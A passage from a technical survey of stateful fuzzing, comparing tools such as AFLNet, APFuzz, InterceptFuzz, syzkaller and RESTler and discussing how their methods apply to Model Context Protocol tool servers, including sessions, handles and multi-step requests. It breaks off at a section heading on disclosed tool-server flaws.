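Liu and colleagues found that AFLNet runs about 20 sequences per second, hundreds of times slower than AFL on programs without state. They suspect this low speed is why choosing states better helped so little, since even a well-chosen state gets few attempts. At that speed, trying the 125 million ordered triples from the previous section would take 72 days instead of 14.

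AFLNet spends its time waiting for the server to start, pausing between messages and running clean-up scripts. It can't skip the pauses because some servers drop the connection if a new message arrives before they reply to the previous one.

One remedy is to save a snapshot of the running server after the prefix, so that the fuzzer can return to that point without sending the prefix again. Daniele argues that this often takes more time than it saves. SnapFuzz partly addresses this objection. It takes a snapshot, replaces network connections with faster local ones and keeps files in memory. Siroš and colleagues cite speedups over AFLNet of up to 62.8 times, but this figure reflects the combined changes, so it doesn't show whether the snapshot alone is worthwhile.

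More speed doesn't guarantee better results either. The comparison by Wang and colleagues includes HNPFuzzer, which keeps AFLNet's use of response codes but delivers messages through shared memory and avoids resetting the server where possible. It ran nearly five times as many sequences per second as AFLNet, but covered only 3.1% more branches and found the same number of crashes. On the internet-telephony server Kamailio, it ran more than twice as many sequences but covered 17% fewer branches. New coverage becomes harder to find as a run goes on, so a fivefold increase in speed shouldn't be expected to bring five times the coverage. Still, these results don't fit the idea that slow resets are the main obstacle.

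### APFuzz: better states, or just more speed?

APFuzz, from February 2026, changes what AFLNet treats as a state and how it mutates messages. It searches the source code for variables that might store the protocol's state, then monitors them during a 30-minute trial run and keeps mainly those that take between three and nine different values. Where this found nothing, Wang and colleagues used variables identified by hand. APFuzz also asks a language model to describe the layout of binary messages so that it can mutate one field at a time. The model identified 67% of the fields in DNS messages exactly, but only 18% of those in SSH messages.

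Wang and colleagues ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours on 13 servers. The crash counts below cover three of them.

| Fuzzer | What it treats as a state | Sequences per second, relative to AFLNet | Branches, relative to AFLNet | Unique crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFLNet | response codes | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| StateAFL | memory snapshots | 0.9 | −0.3% | 12 |
| HNPFuzzer | response codes | 4.9 | +3.1% | 8 |
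| NSFuzz | program variables | 7.2 | +8.6% | 12 |
| APFuzz | program variables | 5.2 | +10.0% | 13 |

APFuzz did best, slightly ahead of NSFuzz, whose method of finding variables it builds on. Most of its average gain over AFLNet came from four servers, where it covered 15% to 46% more branches. On the other nine, it covered about 2% more.

On three of those four servers, APFuzz's state graph contained a single state, so state feedback can't have guided the fuzzing. Speed is a better explanation for at least one of them, the DNS server Dnsmasq, where APFuzz covered 36% more branches than AFLNet, but HNPFuzzer covered 34% more than AFLNet without any of APFuzz's new features.

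The fourth server, Exim, provides the best evidence that a better definition of state can help. The three fuzzers that had abandoned response codes covered between 42% and 46% more branches than AFLNet. One of them, StateAFL, covered 42% more despite running fewer sequences than AFLNet. HNPFuzzer ran almost three times as many sequences as AFLNet but covered only 5% more branches. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because the fuzzers differ in other ways too and Wang and colleagues did not test APFuzz's parts separately.

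### InterceptFuzz and a simple rival

InterceptFuzz, from November 2026, uses no state feedback. It fuzzes wireless protocols in a simulator, where all the devices run in one process and exchange packets in memory instead of over network connections. A developer adds a call to InterceptFuzz at the point where packets pass between devices. The same input always produces the same behaviour.

InterceptFuzz stores the packet sequences it has encountered as a tree, in which each node stands for one exact history. An input consists of a node's number and one new packet. InterceptFuzz replays the packets that lead to the node and then delivers the new one. Unmodified AFL++ mutates the inputs and evaluates them by code coverage alone. From time to time, InterceptFuzz adds the successful sequences to the tree so that later mutations can start from them. On OpenThread, software that connects smart-home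 devices, the normal session had four packets, and by the end the tree was typically 46 packets deep.

Siroš and colleagues compared it with an adapted AFLNet and with a deliberately simple fuzzer called Concat. Concat joins all the messages into one input with separators between them, lets AFL++ mutate that input, and then delivers the messages one by one. Daniele had described this technique in 2024 and knew of no fuzzer that used it. The table shows the median number of branches, over ten runs, that each fuzzer covered beyond those covered in a normal session.

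| Target | Hours per run | AFLNet | Concat | InterceptFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThread | 24 | 1,689 | 3,969 | 4,281 |
| Simulated Wi-Fi | 10 | 233 | 755 | 867 |
| Simulated LTE | 10 | 614 | 525 | 547 |

The differences on LTE, a mobile-phone standard, were not statistically significant. On the other two targets, Concat easily beat AFLNet. In OpenThread, Concat found the same seven distinct crashes as InterceptFuzz, while AFLNet found none. Six of the seven were in code that handles data exchanged after a device has joined the network, and AFLNet never reached that code. Getting past the opening messages was evidently essential on this target, but Concat did so without using any information about the devices' state.

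Protecting the prefix from mutation helped further. InterceptFuzz typically needed 10.5 hours to match the coverage Concat reached in 24. It also found some rare crashes more reliably, including the rarest, which it found in three of ten runs, compared with one of ten for Concat. However, a typical run of either fuzzer found five crashes. InterceptFuzz mutates only one packet at a time, which is a weakness when a bug requires changes to two packets. It must find and store the first change before it can try the second, whereas Concat can change both at once.

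AFLNet was at a disadvantage in this comparison. These protocols have no response codes, so Siroš and colleagues had to label each reply by its type instead. They used a newer implementation of AFLNet and could not explain why it got stuck on OpenThread. Despite its low coverage on the simulated Wi-Fi, AFLNet found 21 distinct crashes there, compared with 20 for InterceptFuzz and 17 for Concat. Most of those crashes occurred in code that unpacks every incoming packet, so finding them depended more on changing a packet's contents than on reaching an unusual state.

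### What tool servers offer a sequence fuzzer

Tool servers return little that resembles FTP's response codes. The `isError` flag in a tool result has only two values, and a search of the notes server returns `false` whether or not it exposes a deleted note. A fuzzer that relied on this flag would get even less information about the server's state than AFLNet got from DCMTK. The results for Concat and InterceptFuzz suggest that this matters little if code coverage is available.

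Messages to tool servers are easier to handle than those in most network protocols. Each tool call is a separate structured request whose arguments are described in the input schema, so there is no need to work out where a message ends or use a language model to infer its fields. Recorded agent sessions could serve as seeds, as recorded network traffic does for AFLNet.

Measuring code coverage takes more adaptation. AFLNet, StateAFL and APFuzz do it by adding instructions to a C or C++ server when it is compiled. A Python server needs a tool such as Atheris, and StateAFL's method of tracking memory would also need changes.

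Resets could be much faster. A harness can avoid network delays by calling a tool's functions inside one process, as InterceptFuzz does with simulated devices. Restarting the process clears what the server held in memory, but it doesn't remove notes from a disk, a database or someone else's web service. A tester still needs a clean-up script or a disposable copy for those.

Crash detection is the part of this approach that transfers least to agent tool servers. The bug counts in these comparisons cover only crashes and memory errors, so they are a poor guide to what the same methods would find in a Python or JavaScript tool, where the oracle has to check what the tool did.

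Replaying a recorded session may also fail when a call needs a value from an earlier reply. The FTP example avoids this problem because the client chose the name `demo` and can use it in every run. But if `create_note` returns a new random identifier each time, a recorded call to `read_note` contains an identifier that no longer exists after a reset. The fuzzer has to read the new identifier from the reply to `create_note` and put it into the call to `read_note`. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025) notes that fuzzers which mutate recorded sessions often fail when a message depends on an earlier reply.

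## syzkaller and RESTler: chaining calls through returned identifiers

The fuzzers syzkaller, which tests the Linux kernel, and RESTler, which tests web services, avoid outdated identifiers by working out which calls return an identifier and which calls need it. Each input is a list of named operations with typed arguments, which is probably the closest thing in established fuzzing to a series of tool calls.

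### File descriptors in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. The call that opens a file returns a small number, called a file descriptor, which the program must supply to read or close the file. A file descriptor is an example of a handle, an identifier that one call returns and a later call must supply.

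A fuzzer that guessed file descriptors would usually guess wrong, so syzkaller relies on descriptions that give the type of each argument and result. In syzkaller's *syscall descriptions*, `open` returns a value of type `fd`, and `read` and `close` each require one. The fuzzer uses these types to build what its developers call a program, which is a list of system calls with concrete arguments. With most of the arguments left out, an example from syzkaller's documentation looks like this:

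```
r0 = open("./file0", ...)
read(r0, ...)
close(r0)
```

Here `r0` stands for the file descriptor that `open` returns in the current run, so the fuzzer can change the file name or insert another call and `read` will still receive the right descriptor.

syzkaller runs its programs in virtual machines, where a small process executes one program at a time and reports errors and coverage. The fuzzer records coverage separately for each call. If the third call in a program reaches new code, the fuzzer removes the other calls one by one and runs the program again each time. It leaves a call out for good if the third call reaches the new code without it. It shortens crashing programs in much the same way, by checking whether the crash still happens. A short program that reliably causes the crash is called a reproducer.

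This approach has worked very well on the kernel. *SyzHarness* (2026) credits syzkaller with finding more than 7,000 vulnerabilities in Linux.

### Calls that affect each other without passing a value

Types show only some of the connections between calls. *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025) calls a dependency explicit when one call returns a value that another needs. A dependency is implicit when two calls use the same data inside the kernel without passing anything between them. On the notes server from the first section, `delete_note` affects what `search_notes` should find, but `search_notes` takes only a search term. A fuzzer that follows identifiers alone would search after deleting only by chance.

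syzkaller handles this with a table that scores how likely one call is to belong before another. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *MOCK*, part of the score comes from the types, and part comes from how often the two calls appear next to each other in the seeds. MoonShine, a tool that prepares seeds for syzkaller, instead analyses the kernel's code for calls that read and write the same data, according to *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025).

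HEALER, from 2021, learns implicit dependencies while it fuzzes. Suppose that, on the notes server, it creates a note, reads it, deletes it and then runs a search that reaches new code. HEALER then tries removing the calls one at a time. The search still reaches the new code without the read, so HEALER drops the read. It keeps the deletion because the search doesn't reach the new code without it, and it keeps the creation because the deletion needs a note to delete. HEALER then records that the deletion and the search are related, and becomes more likely to put `search_notes` after `delete_note`.

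The record is crude. It shows that deletion affects search, but not that a note has to exist first. To improve on this, MOCK trains a small language model on the shortened programs, so that all the earlier calls can influence the choice of the next one. One kernel bug it found takes six calls to trigger: create a network socket, bind it to a local address, connect it, set its options twice, and write to an input device. Xu and colleagues credit the find to the model's tendency to set the options again in that context.

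Xu and colleagues ran each fuzzer five times for a week on three versions of Linux. On average, MOCK covered 6% more branches than syzkaller and 12% more than HEALER. HEALER therefore did worse than syzkaller, contradicting its own published results. They suggest that a reported problem with HEALER's code may explain this. In a separate count of bugs on one kernel version, MOCK found 39, syzkaller 35 and HEALER 30. Learning dependencies from the whole context seems to help a little, but the evidence for learning them in pairs is weak.

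Good seeds helped far more. MOCK's coverage rose by 84% when it started from syzkaller's reproducers for old crashes. Those reproducers came from years of fuzzing, so the comparison favors them, but the difference is still large. It suggests that somebody testing a tool server should collect varied recordings of real sessions before building anything that learns dependencies.

### How many calls the programs contain

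Xu and colleagues also measured the length of the shortened programs that reached new code. The table gives the percentage of each fuzzer's programs by length on Linux 5.10. The last two rows are for runs that started from old reproducers.

| Fuzzer | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| syzkaller | 18.7 | 52.7 | 16.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| HEALER | 16.4 | 53.0 | 18.3 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
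| MOCK | 16.2 | 50.8 | 16.9 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| syzkaller with seeds | 17.1 | 42.4 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| MOCK with seeds | 9.3 | 30.3 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 29.3 |

More than 80% of the programs needed at least two calls. Many of the two-call programs presumably obtain a handle and then use it. The shares for syzkaller running without seeds are close to those that Yuan and colleagues found for failures in distributed systems. But these programs reached new code and mostly didn't reveal bugs, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

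The lengths also depend on the fuzzer. With better seeds, the share of MOCK's programs with five or more calls rose from 9% to 29% on the same kernel. The programs in the first three rows are therefore short partly because of what those fuzzers could build in a week, not just because of what the kernel's code requires.

Crash reproducers would be better evidence, and there are many of them. Google's syzbot service runs syzkaller continuously and publishes the crashes it finds. *KGym* (2024), a benchmark built from these reports, put the number of reported and fixed bugs at more than 5,000. But there seems to be no published count of how many calls the reproducers contain.

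Such a count would still leave out many bugs. The syzbot team reported at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) that only about 40% of the bugs from its ordinary machines had a reproducer, compared with about 75% from a new snapshot-based setup. Bugs that are hard to reproduce may well need longer or more delicate sequences. The number of calls can also be misleading because, according to syzkaller's documentation, some calls in a reproducer may run in parallel. In addition, *SyzHarness* describes "pseudo-syscalls", which developers can use to wrap a series of system calls in one.

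The nearest figure is for the five bugs that only MOCK found, which took an average of 16 calls to reproduce. These sequences are much longer than the programs in the table, but three other fuzzers had missed these bugs. Xu and colleagues don't say whether all the calls were necessary.

### From an interface description to a sequence

Many web services offer a REST API, through which other programs create, read, change and delete items by sending requests to web addresses. The service's developers often publish a machine-readable description of these requests in the OpenAPI format, formerly called Swagger. This description serves the same purpose as a tool's input schema, but it usually covers the replies too.

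RESTler (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2019) uses these descriptions to connect requests. The paper's example is a small blog service with five requests, for listing all posts and for creating, reading, updating and deleting a post. In the description, creating a post returns an integer called `id`, and reading, updating or deleting a post requires an `id`. RESTler infers that the create request is a producer of this identifier and that the read, update and delete requests are consumers.

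RESTler begins with single requests. On an empty blog, it can list the posts or create one, but it can't read one because it has no post identifier yet. It fills in the other arguments from a short list of values, such as an empty string and "sampleString", and sends the request. If the service replies with a success code (200 to 299), RESTler keeps the request as a sequence of length one.

Next, RESTler appends each possible request to each sequence it has kept, if the earlier replies contain the necessary identifiers. For example, after creating a post, it can read, update or delete that post. RESTler discards any sequence whose last request the service refuses. It reports a bug when the service replies with code 500, "internal server error", which usually means the code failed in a way its developers hadn't planned for.

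Atlidakis and colleagues tested the two main ideas on the blog service, where they had planted a bug. The service fails if an update includes the correct checksum, a short code calculated from the post's current text. To trigger the bug, a tester must create a post, read it to get the checksum, and then send an update that includes the checksum.

A version of RESTler that ignored the links between requests never found the bug. It covered up to 130 lines of code, and longer sequences didn't increase this. A version that used the links but ignored refusals found the bug and covered about 150 lines, but it took more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds. The version that used both links and refusals reached the same coverage in fewer than 800 tests and 179 seconds. The experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the bug was designed to need a value from an earlier reply. But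 it shows that a sequence fuzzer can miss such a bug entirely if it has to guess identifiers.

### What longer sequences found in GitLab

GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, was a harder test, with more than 376,000 lines of code. Atlidakis and colleagues fuzzed six parts of its API for five hours each, covering all shorter call sequences before trying longer ones. The table shows how many lines of code had run by the end of each sequence length, excluding those that run when GitLab starts. The last figure in each row is the count when time ran out.

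| Part of the API | 1 request | 2 requests | 3 requests | 4 requests | 5 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 598 | 1,108 | 1,196 | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| Branches | 598 | 1,089 | 1,172 | 1,182 | 1,185 |
| Issues | 816 | 1,163 | 1,163 | | |
| Repositories | 598 | 1,117 | 1,181 | | |
| Groups | 887 | 1,177 | 1,177 | | |
| Projects | 934 | 1,192 | 1,203 | | |

The second request increased code coverage substantially on every API, and the third added little or nothing. A tester who stopped there would have missed the 564 lines that the fourth request added on the Commits API, which was more than the second had added.

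Part of the early gain arises because a fresh GitLab contains no projects, and almost everything in these parts of the API needs one. On the Commits API, RESTler ran only one single-request test. If GitLab had already contained a project, single requests would have reached much more of the API from the start.

RESTler kept the search small. The Commits API has 11 requests with about four settings each, which allows about 85,000 sequences of three requests. RESTler needed only 250 tests to get through length three, according to slides for *RESTler* (2019).

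RESTler found 28 bugs in GitLab, all of which the developers confirmed and fixed. Of these, 22 came from a comparison of three search strategies, each run for five hours. Trying every sequence in order of length found 16. A faster version, which appended each request to only one sequence, found 13. A random walk, which extended a single sequence until it got stuck and then started again, found 21.

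The random walk reached sequences of 13 to 22 requests, while the exhaustive search got no further than five. The extra bugs may not have needed long sequences, though, because the random walk also tried different short combinations. Coverage doesn't explain the result either. On the Commits API, the random walk covered 1,303 lines and found five bugs, while the faster search covered 1,731 lines and found one.

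RESTler never used coverage to choose its tests, and Atlidakis and colleagues measured it only to evaluate the results. *Pythia* (2020) added coverage feedback to this kind of fuzzer. Its example is another GitLab bug, which takes three requests to trigger, one each to create a project, create a branch and make a commit. The results on the Commits API are a reason not to expect too much from coverage feedback alone.

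Atlidakis and colleagues described eight of the bugs in enough detail to work out how many requests each one needs, mostly in *REST-ler* (2018), an earlier version of the work. They did not count the bugs by sequence length themselves. The middle column below shows the number of requests needed on an empty GitLab. The last column follows from the causes they describe and assumes that a suitable project already exists, with a branch, a file and a commit.

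| Bug | From an empty GitLab | With a project ready |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a group with an invalid parent group | 1 | 1 |
| Committing to a branch with an empty name | 2 | 1 |
| Moving a file without giving its old path | 2 | 1 |
| Creating a file with an empty author name | 2 | 1 |
| Editing a file with an empty author name | 3 | 1 |
| Copying a commit to a branch with an empty name | 3 | 1 |
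| Creating two branches at the same moment | 3 | 2 |
| Editing a branch of a project just deleted | 4 | 2 |

On an empty server, seven of the eight bugs need a sequence of requests. Five of those seven need it only to create something for the faulty request to act on, and the fault is in how GitLab checks that single request. Only the other two depend on how requests interact. A tester could have found most of the eight by preparing one project and sending single requests to it, which is a good reason to be careful with claims that a fuzzer's bugs "require" several calls. Researchers chose which bugs to describe, so these eight are not a random sample and the exact proportions mean little.

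RESTler's advantage is that nobody had to prepare the project first, which helps when someone has many unfamiliar services to test and would help with tool servers too.

### A deleted post that can still be read

Looking for code 500 misses any failure in which the service calmly returns something it shouldn't. In *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs*, Atlidakis and colleagues added four rules to catch such failures. One is that nobody should be able to use an item after its deletion. On the blog, a test of this rule takes three requests:

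| Request | Correct reply |
|---|---|
| Create a post | 201, created, with `id` 5889 |
| Delete post 5889 | a success code |
| Read post 5889 | 404, not found |

If the third reply is 200 and contains the post, the service has broken the rule. The same reply would be correct before the deletion, so the oracle has to track what happened earlier.

Inspecting the server's current state might not be enough either. Suppose the service reports a successful deletion but does nothing. Its stored data is unchanged from after the first request, when reading the post was legitimate, so detecting the bug requires a record of the reported deletion. Here the first two requests trigger the bug and the third exposes it. If the service instead marks the post as deleted but the code for reading posts ignores the mark, the third request is part of the trigger.

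The other rules also compare a request with what came before it:

| Rule | What must not happen | Shortest test |
|---|---|---|
| Use after deletion | A deleted item remains usable | Create, delete, read |
| Leftovers | A failed creation leaves something behind | Fail to create, then use the item or its name |
| Wrong parent | An item is usable through a parent it doesn't belong to | Create two parents and a child, then reach the child through the wrong parent |
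| Wrong user | One user's item is usable by another | Create as one user, read as another |

The original fuzzer would not reliably have run these tests, because it was not designed to swap parents or users. Each rule therefore has a checker that sends extra requests after the ordinary ones. RESTler's basic search abandons a sequence as soon as the service refuses a request, so it can miss changes that the refused request made anyway. The checker for leftovers looks for those changes.

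One Azure service broke this assumption. After a faulty request to create an item failed, the service correctly returned an empty list of items. But when the fuzzer sent a valid request to create an item with the same name in another region, the service reported a conflict, so some part of it still held state from the failed request. An oracle that relied on the list would have missed this bug. In an Office 365 messaging service, the wrong-parent checker created two messages, replied to the first and then edited the reply as though it belonged to the second. The service accepted the edit when it should have rejected it.

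Atlidakis and colleagues tested nearly a dozen Microsoft services this way and found about a handful of bugs in almost every one. About a third were violations of the four rules, which the original oracle would have missed, and the rest were internal server errors. The number of requests used to check each rule varied widely. On the two Azure services for which they give figures, the wrong-user checker sent about a third of all requests on one and about half on the other, and found no bugs on either.

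The fuzzer also found one serious problem by accident. To stay within the account's limits, it regularly deleted items it no longer needed. On one Azure service, requests to create or delete a certain kind of item returned quickly but started background work that took minutes. After about five hours of fuzzing, the backlog had severely degraded the service. Each request was acceptable on its own, and none of the four rules covered the combined effect.

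### Applying the method to tool servers

A tool server has much in common with the blog. Many of its tools create, read, change or delete something, and some return handles that other tools require. The four rules would also make sense for many tool servers; for example, nobody should be able to read a deleted note through any protocol.

The main difference is that the Model Context Protocol makes the description of a tool's results optional. RESTler needs that description to connect two requests, as when an API description specifies that creating a post returns an `id`. A tool called `create_note` might return only the text "Created note 5889", while `read_note` asks for a string called `note`. A person or a language model would recognize the connection at once, but the two schemas contain nothing for RESTler's method to match.

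RESTler has the same problem when a web service's description is incomplete. It treats the identifier as an ordinary string and tries values from its short list, unless somebody adds the missing link by hand. The blog experiment suggests that without the link a fuzzer would rarely get past the first call. Adding links by hand is reasonable for one server with 20 tools, but not for hundreds of servers.

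HEALER's learning method doesn't solve this problem either. It can detect that a deletion affects a search, but it can detect that `read_note` needs the number from an earlier reply only after some run has passed that number to it. Recordings of agents at work could help, because the model copies identifiers from text replies into later calls.

Replies from tool servers also give a fuzzer less information about failures. RESTler stops extending a sequence when a request is refused, for example with a 404, and treats a 500 as a bug. A tool server may set `isError` to true in both cases. A fuzzer could still use the flag to discard sequences, but it would need another way to recognise bugs. syzkaller can rely on the kernel's sanitizers for this.

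The rules also need some interpretation when applied to agent tools. In a REST API, a deletion request uses the `DELETE` method, and an address such as `/posts/1/replies/2` shows that reply 2 belongs to post 1. A tool might be called `archive_note` or `clean_up`, and its arguments may not show that a note belongs to a folder. Somebody has to decide whether an archived note should still be readable before a fuzzer can report reading one as a bug.

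Fuzzing speed will vary widely between tool servers. On the Commits API, RESTler ran 3,667 sequences in five hours, or about one every five seconds. Fuzzing a small notes server that runs in the same process as the fuzzer should be thousands of times faster. But many tool servers pass requests on to a web service like GitLab, and a fuzzer testing one of those would face the same delays and account limits as RESTler.

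## The Model Context Protocol: where a server keeps its state

The protocol partly determines how much one tool call can depend on earlier ones. Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol let a server store information about each connected application and use it in later calls. The current version, 2026-07-28, removes that mechanism, and its developers call the protocol stateless. The order of calls can still matter, because most of the state that affects tool calls was never part of the protocol.

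### The handshake and the session

In the previous version, 2025-11-25, an application had to complete a handshake before it could call a tool. It sent an `initialize` request listing its protocol version and the optional features it supported, the server replied with its own, and the application confirmed.

The next step depended on where the server ran. An application can start a local server as a process on the same computer and exchange messages with it directly, so the server can keep state in memory while it runs. A remote server receives web requests from many applications and needs a way to tell them apart. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) allowed the server to issue a session identifier during the handshake, and the application had to include that identifier in every later request. The server could end the session at any time, after which it had to answer requests with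 the old identifier with code 404, and the application had to start again with a new handshake.

A server could get the order of messages wrong, for example by running a tool before the handshake or accepting an identifier after its session had ended. It could also change its list of tools during a session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, describes a database server that adds two tools, `query` and `list_tables`, to its list when `connect_database` is called. A tester who read the list only once, before that call, would never test them.

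The specification didn't define how long a session should last, and applications differed. According to Alexander, ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one until they closed, and web applications typically started one per page load. A server that kept a shopping basket in the session would lose it between two calls from ChatGPT, while a desktop application might use one basket for several unrelated conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, warns that instructions from one conversation could then influence another.

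So the same two calls could trigger a bug through one application but not another. A fuzzer that kept a single session open would test only what a desktop application could do.

### Self-contained requests and handles

Version 2026-07-28 has no handshake and no sessions. Every request carries the protocol version and the application's capabilities, so the server doesn't have to remember them. The main motive was to let companies run several copies of a busy server and have any copy answer any request. With sessions, an application had to keep using the copy that had started its session.

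According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the tools a server lists can no longer vary by connection. They can still differ between users with different permissions, or change when the developer releases an update. The database server now has to list all three tools from the start, and `query` takes an identifier that `connect_database` returns.

That identifier is a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Alexander recommends handles for any state that has to last between calls. Several large services already worked this way. On Stripe's server, for example, `create_customer` returns a customer identifier that other tools accept.

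### The same basket under both versions

Alexander's main example is a shop. The table follows an agent that buys one pair of shoes from a remote server.

| Step | 2025-11-25, with a session | 2026-07-28, with a handle |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | `initialize` returns a session identifier, and the application confirms | not needed |
| Create a basket | not needed, because the session has one | `create_basket` returns `bsk_a1b2c3` |
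| Add the shoes | `add_item`, with the session identifier in the request's header | `add_item`, with `bsk_a1b2c3` as an argument |
| Pay | `checkout`, with the same header | `checkout`, with the same argument |

The new version takes three messages instead of four, but three tool calls instead of two. This changes how a tester would classify some bugs. Suppose `add_item` wrongly accepts a negative quantity. In the old design, one tool call triggers the bug because the session already has a basket. The new design takes two, because the first call has to create a basket. The bug is now sequence-dependent, although the faulty code is the same. As with several of the GitLab bugs, a tester who prepares a basket in advance can still find it with one call.

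Handles also allow combinations that sessions ruled out. A session had one basket, but an agent can now create two, and a faulty server might put the shoes in the wrong one. Alexander imagines an agent that uses several sub-agents to shop for one order. They should share a basket, but each needs its own browser page. With sessions they would share both or neither, but with handles the main agent can pass them all the same basket. One sub-agent could then pay while another is still adding items, a sequence of calls worth testing.

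A fuzzer can track the basket from call to call if the names match, as RESTler does with identifiers in web services. In Alexander's example, both the result and the later argument are named `basket_id`. But the protocol doesn't distinguish handles from other strings, and Alexander leaves a way of marking handles to a future proposal.

### Operations that span several messages

Some tools need to ask the user a question halfway through a call, such as "Delete 3 files?" in an example from Model Context Protocol's preview of the new release. In the old version, the server could send its question while the call stayed open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* replaces this with two separate requests. The server answers the first with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question and, if necessary, a string called `requestState` that records the operation's progress.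 The application collects the user's answer and sends the original call again with the answer and the unchanged string.

The server doesn't need to store anything between the two requests, because the string carries the state. But a hostile client can alter the string. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a client that changes the recorded step and the list of files, so that the server skips the confirmation and deletes different files. The specification therefore requires servers to verify the string whenever it affects access or the tool's behaviour. If a server skips this check, a single forged request can trigger a bug that appears to need two steps.

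Verification doesn't stop a client from using a genuine string twice. The specification recommends tying each string to a user, a specific request and a short expiry time, but it states that these measures don't guarantee single use. If `checkout` requires confirmation, one approval might produce two orders. To prevent that, the server has to record which strings it has already accepted, so it still needs stored state. Testing this takes three requests, one to obtain the string and two to submit it.

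Körbächer points out that the tool's code starts again from the top when the second request arrives. Even with an honest client, a tool that reserves the shoes before asking for confirmation may therefore reserve them twice.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for slow operations. The server answers a tool call with a task identifier, and the application then uses `tasks/get` to check progress, `tasks/update` to answer questions and `tasks/cancel` to ask the server to stop. This part of the protocol is stateful because the server has to store the task's status between these requests. Applications put the task identifier in a header so that the network can send each request to the copy of the server that holds the task.

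The protocol allows a server to acknowledge a cancellation and complete the task anyway. It also allows a task to appear to be waiting for an answer that the server has already accepted. A test oracle that requires immediate changes would wrongly report both as bugs. Answering the same question twice is a better test, because the server should ignore the second answer.

### Stolen identifiers and repeated calls

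The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of "state handle hijacking", in which an attacker obtains or guesses another user's handle and calls a tool with it. The attack works if the server doesn't check that the caller owns the state that the handle refers to. The guide forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends that they generate random handles and tie each one to a user.

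For older versions, the same guide refers readers to its advice on session hijacking, which exploits much the same mistake. Alexander reports that the session manager in the official Python development kit accepted a session identifier without checking that it belonged to the user who sent it. Akamai, a security company, lists session hijacking among the risks that the new version eliminates, but adds that developers now have to build critical security boundaries themselves. Handles are also more exposed than session identifiers were, because they appear in chat logs and prompts to sub-agents.

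RESTler's wrong-user rule fits this bug well. The test takes two calls on an empty server, but one is enough if another user's basket already exists and its handle is easy to guess.

The Tasks extension has a similar problem. Its proposal required servers to check permissions on every request about a task, but Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* found that the published text omits this rule. The official conformance tests list the rule but exclude it, on the grounds that testers can't tell from messages alone whether a server obeys it. Mindgard thinks the omission was probably accidental. The general guide still tells servers with user accounts to verify every request, but a developer who reads only the Tasks text could miss the check.

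The new version also makes repeated calls more likely. Under the old version, a server could let an application reconnect after a broken connection and collect the missed reply. Now the application has to send the call again as a new request. If the server had already added the shoes, the basket may end up with two pairs. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect, "is not directly enforced by MCP".

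A fuzzer can easily repeat a call, but it is harder to decide whether the result is wrong. The repeated call has a new request ID, so it looks like a customer placing a second order. Without an order number or something similar, neither the tool nor the oracle can distinguish the two.

### How much state the sessions held

Alexander's proposal includes an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen repositories of open-source MCP servers. A language model classified each repository by how it uses the session identifier.

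| Use of the session identifier | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Matching requests to connections, with standard code from the TypeScript kit | 3.5% |
| Set up but never read | 2.8% |
| Storing application state | 2.5% |
| Routing requests through a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Tying login data to a session | 0.5% |

Only one server in 40 kept application state in sessions, so removing sessions can't have eliminated many sequence-dependent bugs in the tools themselves. It does eliminate mistakes with handshakes and expired sessions, at least in servers that accept only the new version of the protocol.

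The 90% in the first row would include a notes server that saves its notes to disk and a local server that keeps a browser page open in memory, so not all of them are stateless. Alexander describes local servers of the second kind as the most common stateful servers. The new version's advice to their developers is to switch to handles, but the servers still work if they don't. Some bugs don't involve sessions at all, such as a deleted note that stays in a search index or an export that overwrites an earlier export's file.

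### Migration by late 2026

According to the project's release-day announcement, the four main Model Context Protocol development kits, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, already supported the new version, and Rust support was in beta. The news site Forkast reported that GitHub had removed stored sessions from its server five days before the release, and that version 4.0 of FastMCP, a framework for building servers, works with both old and new clients.

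There seems to be no published count of servers that have migrated. Support in a development kit is weak evidence of migration, because developers still have to install the new version and rewrite any code that relies on sessions. Servers that need sessions can stay on the old protocol, so testers will probably encounter both designs for some time.

Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, converted an old TypeScript server and deleted all the code that tracked sessions. The new kit creates a fresh server object for every request, so a basket stored in that object would be empty at the next call. A test that made only one call would miss the problem.

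The new kit can also answer old clients, but it doesn't preserve their sessions. A developer who needs those sessions has to run the old request handler alongside the new one. If both handlers use the same database, a tester should also try sequences that start in one and finish in the other, such as creating a note in an old session and deleting it with a new-style request.

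## Disclosed flaws in tool servers: one call or several

Tool servers keep a lot of state outside the protocol, so bugs that depend on the order of calls are plausible. Two teams published collections of MCP vulnerabilities in 2026, but neither collection gives the number of calls each flaw needs, so they don't show how common such bugs are. Reports on individual flaws are more useful, though deciding whether a flaw needs several calls often takes some work.

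### Two collections of vulnerabilities

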